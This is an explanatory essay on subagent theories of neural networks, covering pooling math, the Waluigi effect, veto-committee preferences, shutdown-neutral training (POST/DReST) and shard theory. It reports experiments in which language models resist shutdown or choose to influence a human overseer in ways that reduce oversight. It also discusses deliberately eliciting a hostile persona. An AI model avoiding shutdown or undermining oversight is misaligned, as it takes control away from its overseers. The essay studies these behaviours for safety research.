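The subagent that likes verse has an expected score of 0.08 ln 0.08 + 0.02 ln 0.02 + 0.9 ln 0.9, or −0.375, when it acts alone, and −0.360 in the coalition. The subagent that likes jokes has the same two scores, so both gain from the coalition.

The subagent with a taste for verse gains even though verse becomes half as likely, because its favourite is still a plain reply. The coalition takes 3.9 percentage points from verse and gives 2.1 to jokes and 1.8 to plain replies. This subagent loses 0.0289 from the move to jokes and gains 0.0445 from the move to plain replies. The two subagents disagree only about the rare replies. Multiplying their probabilities shrinks the outcomes they disagree about, and rescaling gives most of the freed probability to the outcome they both like best.

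The welfare gap also has a second form,

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − D(P‖Pᵢ)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A member gains if the coalition is more concentrated than it is, by more than enough to make up for the divergence between them. In the example, the coalition's entropy is lower by 0.036 and the divergence is 0.020.

Pooling cannot benefit every subagent when there are only two outcomes. Suppose that a reply is either plain or in verse, and that two equally weighted subagents assign probabilities of 90% and 60% to a plain reply. The pool assigns it 78.6%, since the pool's probability always lies between theirs. The second subagent gains 0.075 because its favourite has become more likely, but the first loses 0.250. If they had different favourites, both would lose, because the pool would make each favourite less likely than the subagent that prefers it does.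 The pool has no third outcome to which it can move the probability freed by their compromise.

Linear pooling cannot make every member gain either, however many outcomes there are. In the example with three replies, it gives them probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, and each subagent's score falls to −0.417. The general proof takes the weighted average of the members' welfare gaps. The first two terms of this average sum to a negative number, because a linear mixture of different distributions always has more entropy than its members have on average. The divergence term can only lower the total, so at least one member loses.

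Lee and colleagues point out that linear pooling amounts to picking a member at random and letting it act for everyone. This does not answer the critic of coalitional agency who expected subagents to choose a random leader and let the leader maximise, because a leader in a linear pool draws replies from its own distribution and does not maximise anything. A leader that maximised would always reply plainly, and both subagents would score −0.105.

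That score also shows a weakness in the measure. A subagent acting alone could have raised its score from −0.375 to −0.105 by always choosing its favourite, a far larger gain than it gets from joining the coalition. The welfare gap compares the coalition with a subagent that does not maximize its own utility, so much of the apparent benefit of cooperation may come from acting more predictably, which needs no partner. One can reply that subagents choose nothing and are tendencies that produce outcomes at certain rates, but then it is less clear why a higher score counts as a benefit to them.

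Training doesn't remove this difficulty. It scores a network on text people have written, which the network cannot make more predictable, but the welfare gap scores a subagent on outcomes the coalition produces. The coalition can therefore raise the score by repeating itself.

Logarithmic pooling is also somewhat at odds with Ngo's own case for coalitions. Adding up weighted logarithms gives the same weighted average of utilities that he criticised in the example of Alice and Bob dividing a cake. The pool avoids the all-or-nothing result because it randomises instead of always choosing the outcome with the highest total, but it still rewards exaggeration. If the subagent that likes verse pretended that its probabilities were 8%, 0.01% and 91.99%, the coalition would almost stop telling jokes, and the subagent's score by its true utilities would rise from −0.360 to −0.218. Logarithmic pooling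 therefore lacks a property Ngo wanted, which is that each party does best by following the procedure honestly.

### Coalitions that cannot form

With three or more outcomes, every member may gain, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose three subagents each give 98% probability to a different reply and 1% to each of the other two. A subagent gains only if the coalition chooses that subagent's favourite more than 98% of the time, which the coalition can't do for all three, whatever the weights. Lee and colleagues prove the same for any number of such subagents and call them fundamentally incompatible.

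One might also try to get a coalition easily by copying an agent and altering the copies very slightly. The alterations have to cancel out, so if one copy becomes flatter than the original, another usually becomes sharper, and the sharper copy loses. Lee and colleagues conclude that small alterations cannot make every copy gain, but their theorem excludes the case where no copy becomes sharper or flatter to a first approximation, and the chatbot is such a case. Two near-copies of the coalition, one with probabilities of about 4.5%, 3.7% and 91.8% and the other with the verse and jokes figures swapped, also pool to 4.1%, 4.1% and 91.8%. Both copies' scores rise from −0.3400 to −0.3397. Near-copies can therefore pass the test that every member gain, at least when their differences are balanced.

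### Parts of parts

Logarithmic pooling meets Kulveit's demand for a single type of object, because a pool of probability distributions is another probability distribution. It is also consistent across levels, because replacing a subagent with smaller subagents that pool to it, and dividing its weight among them, does not change the coalition's distribution. Multiplying gains across bargaining societies does not generally have this property.

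However, who benefits does depend on the level. Suppose the subagent that likes verse consists of two equally weighted parts, with probabilities of about (8.1%, 0.2%, 91.6%) and (6.8%, 16.9%, 76.3%) for verse, jokes and plain replies. Pooling these gives the subagent's usual 8%, 2% and 90%. The subagent still gains from joining the coalition, and so does its second part, whose score rises from −0.690 to −0.431. But the score of the first part, which strongly dislikes jokes, falls from −0.297 to −0.435.

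Lee and colleagues prove that one can always split a member of a coalition so that the member gains and one of its parts loses. A coalition that benefits all its members may therefore harm one of their parts. This is a version of Garrabrant's problem of where to draw the boundaries between parts. It also matters for Kulveit's hope of defining what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts, since the answer will depend on which parts one counts.

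### One set of outputs, many sets of subagents

The most serious problem for anyone who wants to find subagents in a network comes from a theorem that Lee and colleagues present as a strength. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be produced exactly by pooling subagents. This holds for any number of subagents, two or more, and for any weights, as long as at least two are nonzero. The subagents can all differ from one another and from the whole.

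The proof works by choosing every subagent but one arbitrarily, then solving for the last one. With two equally weighted subagents, the first can be any distribution Q, and the second must then be proportional to P²/Q. This method gives as many pairs as one wants for the chatbot. All three pairs below pool to the same 4.1%, 4.1% and 91.8%.

| First subagent (verse, joke, plain) | Second subagent (verse, joke, plain) | First one's score, alone and in the coalition | Second one's score, alone and in the coalition |
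|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, 2%, 90% | 2%, 8%, 90% | −0.375, −0.360 | −0.375, −0.360 |
| 11.6%, 1.3%, 87.1% | 1.3%, 11.6%, 87.1% | −0.426, −0.392 | −0.426, −0.392 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.002%, 0.2%, 99.8% | −0.11, −4.42 | −0.01, −0.70 |

In the last row, a chatbot that hardly ever writes verse contains a subagent that would write it 98% of the time, but the other subagent almost completely cancels it out. If verse were sabotage, one could use the same arithmetic to find a saboteur in a harmless system. Requiring every member to gain would exclude the last row but leave the first two and infinitely many pairs in between.

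Collecting more outputs doesn't help, because the recipe works separately for every prompt. For instance, Q could be a rival company's chatbot, provided that it uses the same vocabulary and gives every word some probability. The recipe then yields a partner that, pooled with the rival, reproduces the first chatbot exactly. Lee and colleagues also show that one can fix several subagents in advance and still complete the coalition by adding at least two more. Outputs alone therefore can't show whether a particular subagent is present.

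They see this flexibility as realistic, since a person may have any number of overlapping desires, such as for food, rest or company. That is reasonable if the theory is meant to describe agents. But Ngo's plan also requires searching for subagents inside networks, so the theory has to favour some decompositions over others. It could require subagents to be simple, to stay the same across prompts, or to match parts of the network that an experimenter can switch off separately. The theorems contain no such requirement. Kulveit's test would add one, because a subagent that researchers have to calculate from the network's outputs does not help them predict those outputs.

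### The Waluigi effect

Ngo had said that a theory of subagents should account for the Waluigi effect: after developers train a language model to have a wanted trait, such as helpfulness, users may find it easier to prompt the model into showing the opposite trait. The effect is named after a Nintendo character, the spiteful counterpart of the good-natured Luigi. One informal explanation is that once a model has learned exactly what helpfulness is, only a small change is needed for it to produce hostility. Lee and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which Luigi and Waluigi are subagents and training changes their weights.

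They first define each subagent's profile,

vᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o) − Σ P(o′) log Pᵢ(o′)

which is how much the subagent likes an outcome compared with what it gets from the coalition on average. The product of two profiles, averaged over the coalition's behaviour, is written ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩. If it is negative, the two subagents are opposed, and otherwise they count as aligned. The size of a profile, ‖vᵢ‖, is the square root of ⟨vᵢ, vᵢ⟩. When the weights change by small amounts Δβᵢ, the logarithm of each outcome's probability changes by about Σ Δβᵢ vᵢ(o).

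Now let Luigi's weight rise by δ, and suppose that total behaviour may change by no more than ε, measured in the same way as the size of a profile. Apart from a small error term, the theorem is

Σ (rise in weight of i) × |⟨vᵢ, v_L⟩| ≥ δ‖v_L‖² − ε‖v_L‖ − Σ (fall in weight of j) × ⟨vⱼ, v_L⟩

where L stands for Luigi, the first sum covers the subagents opposed to him and the last covers those aligned with him. In words, a larger weight for Luigi pushes the model's behaviour in his direction. If behaviour isn't allowed to move that far, something has to push it back. Either his opponents gain weight or his allies lose it.

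For example, suppose Luigi gives kind, neutral and hostile replies probabilities of about 76%, 19% and 5%, Waluigi reverses these numbers, and an indifferent third subagent gives each type one third. If Luigi and Waluigi each have 20% of the weight, they cancel out, and the model gives each type of reply a third of the time. If Luigi's weight rises to 30%, with the increase taken from the indifferent subagent, kind replies rise to 38% and hostile ones fall to 29%. To keep behaviour exactly the same, Waluigi's weight must also rise to 30%. If behaviour may change by up to ε = 0.05, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least 5.6 percentage points, and with a limit of 0.12 it doesn't have to rise at all.

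Most of the conclusion is therefore built into the assumption that behaviour barely changes, but developers train a model to be kinder because they want its behaviour to change. The theorem requires Waluigi's weight to rise only when the rise in Luigi's weight would by itself change behaviour by more than the limit. Training could stay within the limit by raising Luigi's weight less, but the theorem takes that rise as given.

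Lee and colleagues give two reasons for the limit. One is that developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its original version, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If they allow a small divergence of B, then ε is about √(2B). This constraint is realistic but may not be tight enough to matter. With B = 0.02, ε is 0.2, and Luigi's weight in the example could rise by more than 17 points before the theorem implied anything about Waluigi.

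Their other reason is that a coalition in which every member gains should stay that way. They prove that if a distribution has such a decomposition, so does every distribution close enough to it. But however small this region is, a small enough rise in Luigi's weight keeps the distribution inside it without any help from Waluigi. The proof of the Waluigi theorem uses only the limit itself, not the requirement that every member gain.

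The paper's clearest statement of the effect is empty, because no coalition can meet all its conditions. Lee and colleagues conclude that if Waluigi is Luigi's only opponent and no aligned subagent loses weight, Waluigi's weight must rise whenever the limit on behaviour is tight enough. But the weights always add up to one, so if Luigi's weight rises and no aligned subagent's weight falls, Waluigi's must fall. Both changes push behaviour in the same direction, and together they move it further than a tight limit would allow. The general inequality doesn't have this problem, because another subagent can lose weight while Luigi and Waluigi both gain it, as the indifferent one does in the example.

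*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* claims in its abstract that bringing out a benevolent persona "induces an antagonistic counterpart". Its summary for general readers on the conference's page uses the more cautious "may force", which is closer to what the inequality supports.

The choice of decomposition matters here too. To prove that nearby distributions also have decompositions in which every subagent gains, Lee and colleagues multiply each subagent's probabilities by P′/P, where P′ is the model's new distribution, and rescale. The altered subagents pool to P′ with the same weights as before. We can therefore describe any small training step as a slight change in every subagent, with all the weights fixed, so we cannot tell from the outputs before and after training whether Waluigi's weight has grown.

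A larger weight for Waluigi also doesn't by itself explain the effect that users notice. If total behaviour has hardly changed, hostile replies to the same prompt can't have become much more common. One possible explanation is that a hostile prompt removes Luigi from the coalition. In the example, removing him before training leaves Waluigi with a quarter of the remaining weight, and 45% of replies are hostile. If training has raised both of their weights to 30%, removing Luigi leaves Waluigi with three sevenths of the rest, and 54% of replies are hostile. That increase would look like the Waluigi effect, but an experiment would have to check whether hostile prompts do remove Luigi.

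### Bringing out a bad persona on purpose

Lee and colleagues also use their model to recommend bringing out Waluigi deliberately and then suppressing him. They call this "Waluigi shattering" and prove that it can reduce bad behaviour more than strengthening Luigi alone.

Let A be the set of bad outcomes, and let g be a function equal to 1 − P(A) on bad outcomes and −P(A) on all others. For a small change in behaviour, the change in the probability of a bad outcome is roughly the product of that change with g, averaged as before. If developers can only adjust the weights of existing subagents, the most they can achieve within the limit ε is

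ε × (size of the part of g that the existing profiles can reproduce)

Training the model to express Waluigi adds a profile. If part of that profile is both new and correlated with bad outcomes, the combined profiles can reproduce more of g, so developers can reduce bad replies further. For example, suppose 10% of replies are bad, so that g has size 0.3, and the existing profiles reproduce a part of size 0.18. With ε = 0.1, developers can reduce bad replies to about 8.2%. If the new profile lets them reproduce all of g, they can reduce bad replies to about 7%.

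This is correct, but it only means that an extra control helps if it affects the thing one wants to change. The formula contains the square of the new profile's correlation with bad outcomes, so an equally novel profile that disfavours them as strongly as a villain's favours them would help just as much. The comparison also counts only the second stage towards the limit ε, although training a model to behave badly changes it too, and some of the bad behaviour might survive the attempt to suppress it. And training adjusts a network's individual weights, so it may be able to change behaviour in ways that no combination of the existing subagents' profiles could.

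The paper and its appendices contain proofs and constructed examples but no experiments on a trained network. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in a note on scope that their results do not identify a circuit or a persona in any particular model, and that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are "heuristic names for directions or components" of a probability model. They offer the theorems as a baseline that applies if a network contains components that combine as the theorems assume.

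The advice to bring out a bad persona before suppressing it can be tested without settling what the real subagents are. An experimenter could train one copy of a model only towards good behaviour and train another as the advice recommends. Both copies should end up equally far from the original model, and the experimenter would then count their bad replies to prompts that neither had seen. If the second copy did no better, that would count against using the theorem as a guide to training. If it did better, the theory would get only modest support, because the second copy would also have seen many more examples of what to avoid.

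## From a theory of subagents to a training method for shutdown

Another line of work, on agents that leave some options unranked, has led to a method for training AI systems not to resist shutdown. Researchers have already tried it on language models. Of all the work connected with subagents, this comes closest to the practical benefit that defenders of deconfusion promise, but the idea of subagents may have contributed little to the method.

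### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth began with financial markets. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, he says he wanted to treat a market as an expected utility maximiser, because that would make it much easier to reason about. He then came across a result in economics showing that even an ideal market, which nobody can beat, generally has no utility function. What it buys depends on each trader's wealth, which depends on earlier trades.

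Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, turned this into a general model of an agent as a committee that changes what it has only if every member agrees. Suppose David and John share a pizza and value three toppings as follows.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David will swap mushroom for pepperoni, which they both prefer. But if they have either of those, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to either of the others. So the committee has incomplete preferences. It doesn't rank anchovy against the other two toppings, and it can't regard all three as equal because both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

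Decision theorists often argue that an agent without a utility function can be exploited. A swindler can offer it a series of trades that it accepts one by one, until it is back where it started but with less money. This can't happen to the committee, because every trade it accepts makes both members better off, so no series of trades can return it to its starting point.

Wentworth also argued the converse, that any preferences over a finite number of options can be described as those of a veto committee if they contain no cycles. The smallest such committee has as many members as the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example. But being able to describe preferences this way doesn't show that a committee exists. A single person who cannot choose between anchovy and the other toppings fits the same table, whether or not anything in their head resembles David or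 John. Wentworth did not cover uncertain outcomes, and called extending the argument to them a wide-open problem.

### Why the members might sign a contract

Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that the members of such a committee can gain by agreeing to give up some of their vetoes, which Wentworth had missed. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023), the source of the pizza example, sets out Soares's argument.

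Suppose that half the time the committee has mushroom and someone offers it anchovy, and half the time it has anchovy and someone offers it pepperoni. If David and John both keep their vetoes, the committee refuses both offers, and David gets an average utility of 2 and John gets 1.5. If John gives up his veto on the first swap and David gives up his on the second, the committee ends up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2. The committee now ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so its preferences are complete.

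The same contract can be a bad deal for one member if the two situations aren't equally likely. If the first arises only a quarter of the time, David's average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell fix this by randomising. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one third. The committee then has anchovy exactly as often as before, but pepperoni replaces all the mushroom, so both members gain 0.25.

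Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to turn itself into a utility maximiser. They add that a designer, evolution or neural network training might make the change for it. They present their argument as a sketch. The argument assumes that the members have the same beliefs about future offers, and that they ignore the future when trading but consider it when signing the contract. The members also have to agree on how to share the gains.

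Elliott Thornley, a philosopher now at MIT, objected in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument covers only one way of choosing, which he calls a "myopic veto rule". He accepts that this rule can leave an agent worse off than necessary. Suppose the committee has mushroom and knows that it can swap first to anchovy and then to pepperoni. If it considers one swap at a time, it refuses anchovy and stays with mushroom, but if it compares whole plans, it makes both swaps because both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom. It doesn't need to rank anchovy against anything to do this.

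An agent can also protect itself without looking ahead. Earlier in 2023, Thornley proposed that an agent with incomplete preferences should never settle for an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has traded pepperoni for anchovy would then refuse to trade anchovy for mushroom, which it ranks below pepperoni. Sami Petersen developed a similar formal rule the same year. In reply to the argument for contracts, he wrote that an agent can avoid dominated strategies (ones that leave it worse off than another it could have followed) without completing its preferences, however large or complex the series of decisions is.

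These replies refute the claim that only a utility maximiser can avoid throwing away gains. They are weaker against the prediction about training, because training might produce a complete ranking even though other solutions exist. Thornley's rule also makes the agent's choices depend on its past. Before any trades, the agent had no preference between anchovy and mushroom, but once it has given up pepperoni it will always keep the anchovy.

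### No preference about when to stop

Thornley wanted to use incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem, the problem of designing an agent that works competently, shuts down when people ask it to, and does not try to prevent or cause the request. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a theorem of Thornley's that shows why this is difficult. The theorem concerns an agent that can block a shutdown button, press it or leave it alone. Under fairly standard assumptions, the agent blocks the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is not pressed, and presses it if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two.

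An agent with complete preferences lacks a preference between two options only when it values them exactly equally, so a small improvement to either one creates a preference. If the agent values stopping now exactly as much as working for another hour, one extra coin for the hour's work gives it a reason to block the shutdown button. An agent with a gap in its preferences would still have no preference after the coin was added, just as the committee refuses to swap anchovy for either mushroom or pepperoni, even though it prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

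Philosophers were discussing such gaps long before anyone applied them to AI. Someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, and a slightly higher salary in law may not settle the matter, though it would if the two careers were equally good. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) cites Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang for the view that incomplete preferences are sometimes appropriate, and Robert Aumann for his 1962 theory of utility without completeness. It cites Caspar Hare (2010) and Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield (2014) on how to choose under risk with such preferences.

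Thornley applies the idea to trajectories, meaning everything that happens up to the moment the agent shuts down. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length, so that it makes good use of whatever time it has, but no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

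Thornley and colleagues argue that such an agent need not decide at random whether to resist shutdown, because outside a laboratory no action fixes the moment of shutdown. Each action leaves some chance of stopping early and some chance of stopping late, so the agent is choosing between gambles over the same set of lengths, and POST allows it to have preferences between those gambles. They want the agent to be neutral, which means that it never gives up anything it values to make one length more likely than another.

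In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) give such a choice to a language model that has to draft a speech. The model can leave the chances of shutdown as they are, or spend some of its effort making a late shutdown more likely.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Chance of late shutdown | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 60% | 4 | 40% | 9 | 6.0 |
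| Change them | 30% | 3 | 70% | 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximised its expected score would change the chances, but a neutral model compares the scores at each length separately. Changing the chances would lower the score by a point at either length, so the neutral model does not change them.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST and some further conditions imply a stronger rule, which he calls Neutrality+. The agent ranks a gamble X by

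u(X | l₁) + u(X | l₂) + … + u(X | lₙ)

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the trajectory turns out to have length l. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. The speech scores 13 if the model leaves the chances alone and 11 if it changes them. Cullen and colleagues compare such an agent to a person who is certain that they cannot affect their chance of dying at any moment.

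The argument depends largely on two of the conditions. The first is that an agent with no preference between two gambles will not give anything up to shift probability from one to the other. Thornley and colleagues find the alternative foolish, like freely choosing to settle something by tossing a coin and then paying to bias the coin. The second is that resisting shutdown always uses up something, such as computing time that could have gone into the task. If an agent could resist shutdown without giving anything up, neutrality would give it no reason not to.

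Neutrality itself can reduce performance. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance, and the speech is one example, because the neutral choice gives up half a point on average. The loss could be much larger. For example, a delivery robot might be likely to run out of power unless it spends five minutes charging. If running out of power counts as shutdown, a neutral robot won't charge, because for any given operating time, charging leaves five fewer minutes for deliveries. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful. In a case like this, developers would probably have to reward charging as part of the job.

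### Training an agent to vary its choice

Ordinary training teaches an agent to always choose whichever length earns the most reward. To make the agent choose randomly instead, Thornley and colleagues use a reward scheme called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. They first tried it in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. Shutdown comes after a fixed number of moves, but the agent can delay it by stepping on a particular square, the delay button.

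The agent plays the same board many times in a row. It cannot remember or observe which lengths it chose before. For a coin of value c, it receives

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current attempt, N is the number of earlier attempts with the same length, k is the number of lengths available and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect at the length it chose, makes a perfect short attempt worth as much as a perfect long one.

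In an example with λ = 0.9 and two lengths, where the agent always collects everything it can, the first attempt earns 1. If that attempt was long, another long one earns 0.95 and a short one earns 1.05. Over 64 attempts, an agent that always chooses the same length earns about 19, while one that tosses a fair coin each time earns about 67 on average. An agent that remembered its choices could earn about 102 by making 32 long attempts followed by 32 short ones, so the scheme depends on keeping the agent from knowing what it chose before.

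Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that any policy that maximizes expected reward over a series of two or more attempts chooses evenly between the lengths and collects all it can at each. The theorem appears to be too strong for long series. With the same numbers, an agent that makes a long attempt 30% of the time gets a reward of about 67.6 over 64 attempts, slightly more than the 66.9 from an even split, because the length it seldom chooses becomes very valuable late in the series. This may not matter much in practice. If training credits each choice only with the reward from that attempt, whichever length the agent has been choosing less often brings more reward, which pushes the agent back towards an even split.

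### From gridworlds to language models

Thornley and colleagues score the agent on neutrality and usefulness. They measure neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 if it splits evenly between two lengths and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measure usefulness as the fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

In their main gridworld, the agent has four moves, or eight if it presses the delay button. The most valuable coin it can reach is worth 2 in four moves and 3 in eight. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, over 131,072 attempts each. The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button, and scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, and scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Thornley and colleagues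 conclude that little is lost by making agents neutral, because the DReST agents learned to be useful about as quickly as the ordinary ones. But their measure of usefulness leaves out the main loss, which is that an agent that collects 2 half the time and 3 the other half gets less than one that collects 3 every time.

They also tested the case where m is unknown. They left out the division by m, fixed the value of one coin at 1 and varied the value of the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, but an agent that chooses the same length 89% of the time also scores 0.5.

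These agents each learned a single gridworld by filling in a table of what to do on each square. Cullen and colleagues then used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 gridworlds, and tested them on 200 others whose layouts the networks had never seen.

| Training | Neutrality on new boards | Usefulness on new boards |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
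| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The DReST networks were more useful than the ordinary networks on new boards, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary networks had done better on the training boards, so a likely explanation is that random choices kept the DReST networks from memorising those boards. If so, other ways of adding randomness might help ordinary networks just as much.

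Their first language model was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. They described gridworlds to it in words and let it pick from five courses of action. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that after ordinary training it chose the button and the larger coin in all 1,000 test cases. After DReST training, it chose the best long option 436 times and the best short one 564 times. They then gave it 100 scenarios in which influencing a human overseer would increase its expected reward but reduce human oversight. The model with ordinary training chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST model 47% of the time. This is a large drop, but a model that had learned to answer at random would score about 50%.

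The later experiments deal with this problem. Cullen and colleagues trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 questions about tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each question offered a better and a worse result from a short run, and a better and a worse result from a long one. On 500 new questions about other kinds of task, both models split their choices almost exactly evenly between the better short option and the better long one. The researchers then gave the models 500 questions like the one about the speech, for which DReST had not trained them.

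| Model | Average probability of changing the chances of shutdown | Questions on which this was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before DReST | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen after DReST | 30% | 1% |
| Llama before DReST | 42% | 53% |
| Llama after DReST | 23% | 0% |

Random answering would have pulled these averages towards 50%, but both models ended well below that. Training on choices with certain outcomes changed how they chose between gambles, in the direction Thornley's theory predicts. This is the best evidence so far that at least part of the theory holds for trained networks.

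A neutral model should change the chances of shutdown when doing so would raise the score at every length. Qwen tended to do this, but Llama tended not to, so Llama wasn't neutral, though its behavior might be safe. It may have learned the cruder rule of avoiding anything to do with the timing of shutdown.

Neither model is neutral in the strict sense, which requires never giving something up to change the chances of each length. If Qwen had a 30% chance of doing this in each choice, it would have a 97% chance of doing it at least once in ten independent choices. Developers could remove nearly all of these cases by making a model always give its most likely answer. But the model would then no longer choose at random between lengths, which is how Thornley defines the lack of a preference.

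The models also all chose from short lists of options with the scores written out, so none of them had to notice a chance to avoid shutdown during a long task. Cullen and colleagues plan tests in more realistic settings and want to find out whether POST is easier to instil than good values. Thornley expects it to be, because POST is a simple condition and trainers can easily see how long a trajectory was. If it isn't easier to instil, POST would make a poor failsafe for a model whose values have gone wrong.

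A plain instruction might work as well on today's models. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who warned thirteen models that continuing with a set of maths problems would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Asking them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4, which needed to be told that shutdown took priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by also telling them how to comply. Thornley's method is for models that might disregard such instructions, so these results don't count against it, but they do mean that it has yet to solve a problem that simpler methods cannot.

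### What the subagent debate contributed

The shutdown problem comes from agent foundations, where Soares, Fallenstein and two colleagues posed it in 2015. Thornley's theorem extends their work. It is harder to show that research on subagents led to the solution. Thornley knew *Why Subagents?* and had criticised its veto policy by February 2023, but in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) he says that he used his theorem to identify the proposal. The theorem assumes complete preferences, so one can escape its conclusion by allowing incomplete ones. A philosopher who had read Aumann and Chang could have taken that step without thinking about committees. Thornley and colleagues, who still called the scheme the Incomplete Preferences Proposal in an early version of their paper, list no work by Wentworth in their references.

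The two ideas also lead to different behaviour. Under Wentworth's theorem, a POST agent would be a committee of two members who agree about trajectories of the same length. One member ranks every longer trajectory above every shorter one, and the other does the reverse. If each member could veto changes, the committee would keep whatever length it already had and never press the delay button. Thornley would call that a preference for the shorter trajectory, and DReST would train it away. DReST's reward scheme does not refer to parts, vetoes or bargaining.

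Wentworth and Lorell's essay could not have inspired the proposal either, because it was a response to Thornley's entry in the AI Alignment Awards, a research contest. Its contribution was to warn that if the two imaginary members made a contract, the agent might come to prefer a good long trajectory to a short one, and the short one to a poor long one. The agent would then have a reason to delay shutdown whenever it could do good work in the extra time. The replies showed that this is not inevitable and made it clearer that the agent's rule for making a series of choices matters as much as its preferences. Thornley and colleagues cite both Petersen's formal treatment and Thornley's own earlier essay on such rules.

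Thornley's rule is a good one, but it can cause trouble by making an agent firmly choose a later shutdown. Suppose an agent gives up a short trajectory worth 2 for a long one worth 1, and someone then offers it a short one worth 1. Under the rule, the agent refuses because it has already turned down a better short trajectory.

Experimenters could directly test Wentworth and Lorell's warning that incomplete preferences do not last. Cullen and colleagues measured their models after DReST training, but a company would probably go on to train a model for other purposes. Experimenters could do the same, training a DReST model further with ordinary rewards on a few kinds of task where longer runs earn more reward. The model would almost certainly learn to prefer longer runs on those tasks. If it also began giving up reward to delay shutdown on other tasks, Wentworth and Lorell would have been right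 to worry.

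## Whether trained networks contain parts that act like subagents

Unlike Thornley's training method, Ngo's plan depends on whether trained networks contain subagents, because someone has to find them once the theory is finished. Some of his critics expect trained networks to be too messy to contain any. Experimenters have to look inside a network to find out, because many different coalitions of subagents could produce the same outputs.

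### What would count

To show that a network contains a subagent, an experimenter first has to locate a candidate part, for example by altering it and seeing what changes. That part must have something like a goal and compete or bargain with other parts. Describing the network as several agents should also predict its behaviour better than describing it as one.

Locating a part is the easiest of these, but a part can influence what a network does without having goals of its own. The map on the wall of a taxi office has no goals, yet moving a pin on it will send the taxis to a different street.

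Competing also requires less than bargaining does. Two parts compete if strengthening one reduces the other's influence, which happens whenever a network adds up considerations for and against a move. If they bargain, each part's share also depends on what it would get without a deal, as in Nash's bargaining solution.

### Shard theory and the mouse

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that human values consist of "shards", which influence a person's decisions when particular situations activate them. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The person's brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend. Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans, so a child's juice shard supports plans that lead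 to juice.

A reader pointed out that lampreys seem to choose in much this way. Separate regions of a lamprey's brain bid to flee, track prey or cling to a rock, and another region lets the strongest bid control the muscles. Another reviewer complained that most of the theory's true claims were already in the literature on active inference and on minds made of many agents.

*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the idea to any agent that learns from rewards, including artificial ones. It therefore predicts that trained networks will have several goals, and that the active goal will depend on how closely a situation resembles those in which the network earned its rewards.

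Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tested this under Turner's supervision in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied a network with 3.5 million weights that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

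They analysed about 5,000 mazes in which the path forked, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. Always guessing that the mouse would take the cheese branch was right 71.4% of the time, while a formula using three distances was right 82.4%. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps the mouse would have to take.

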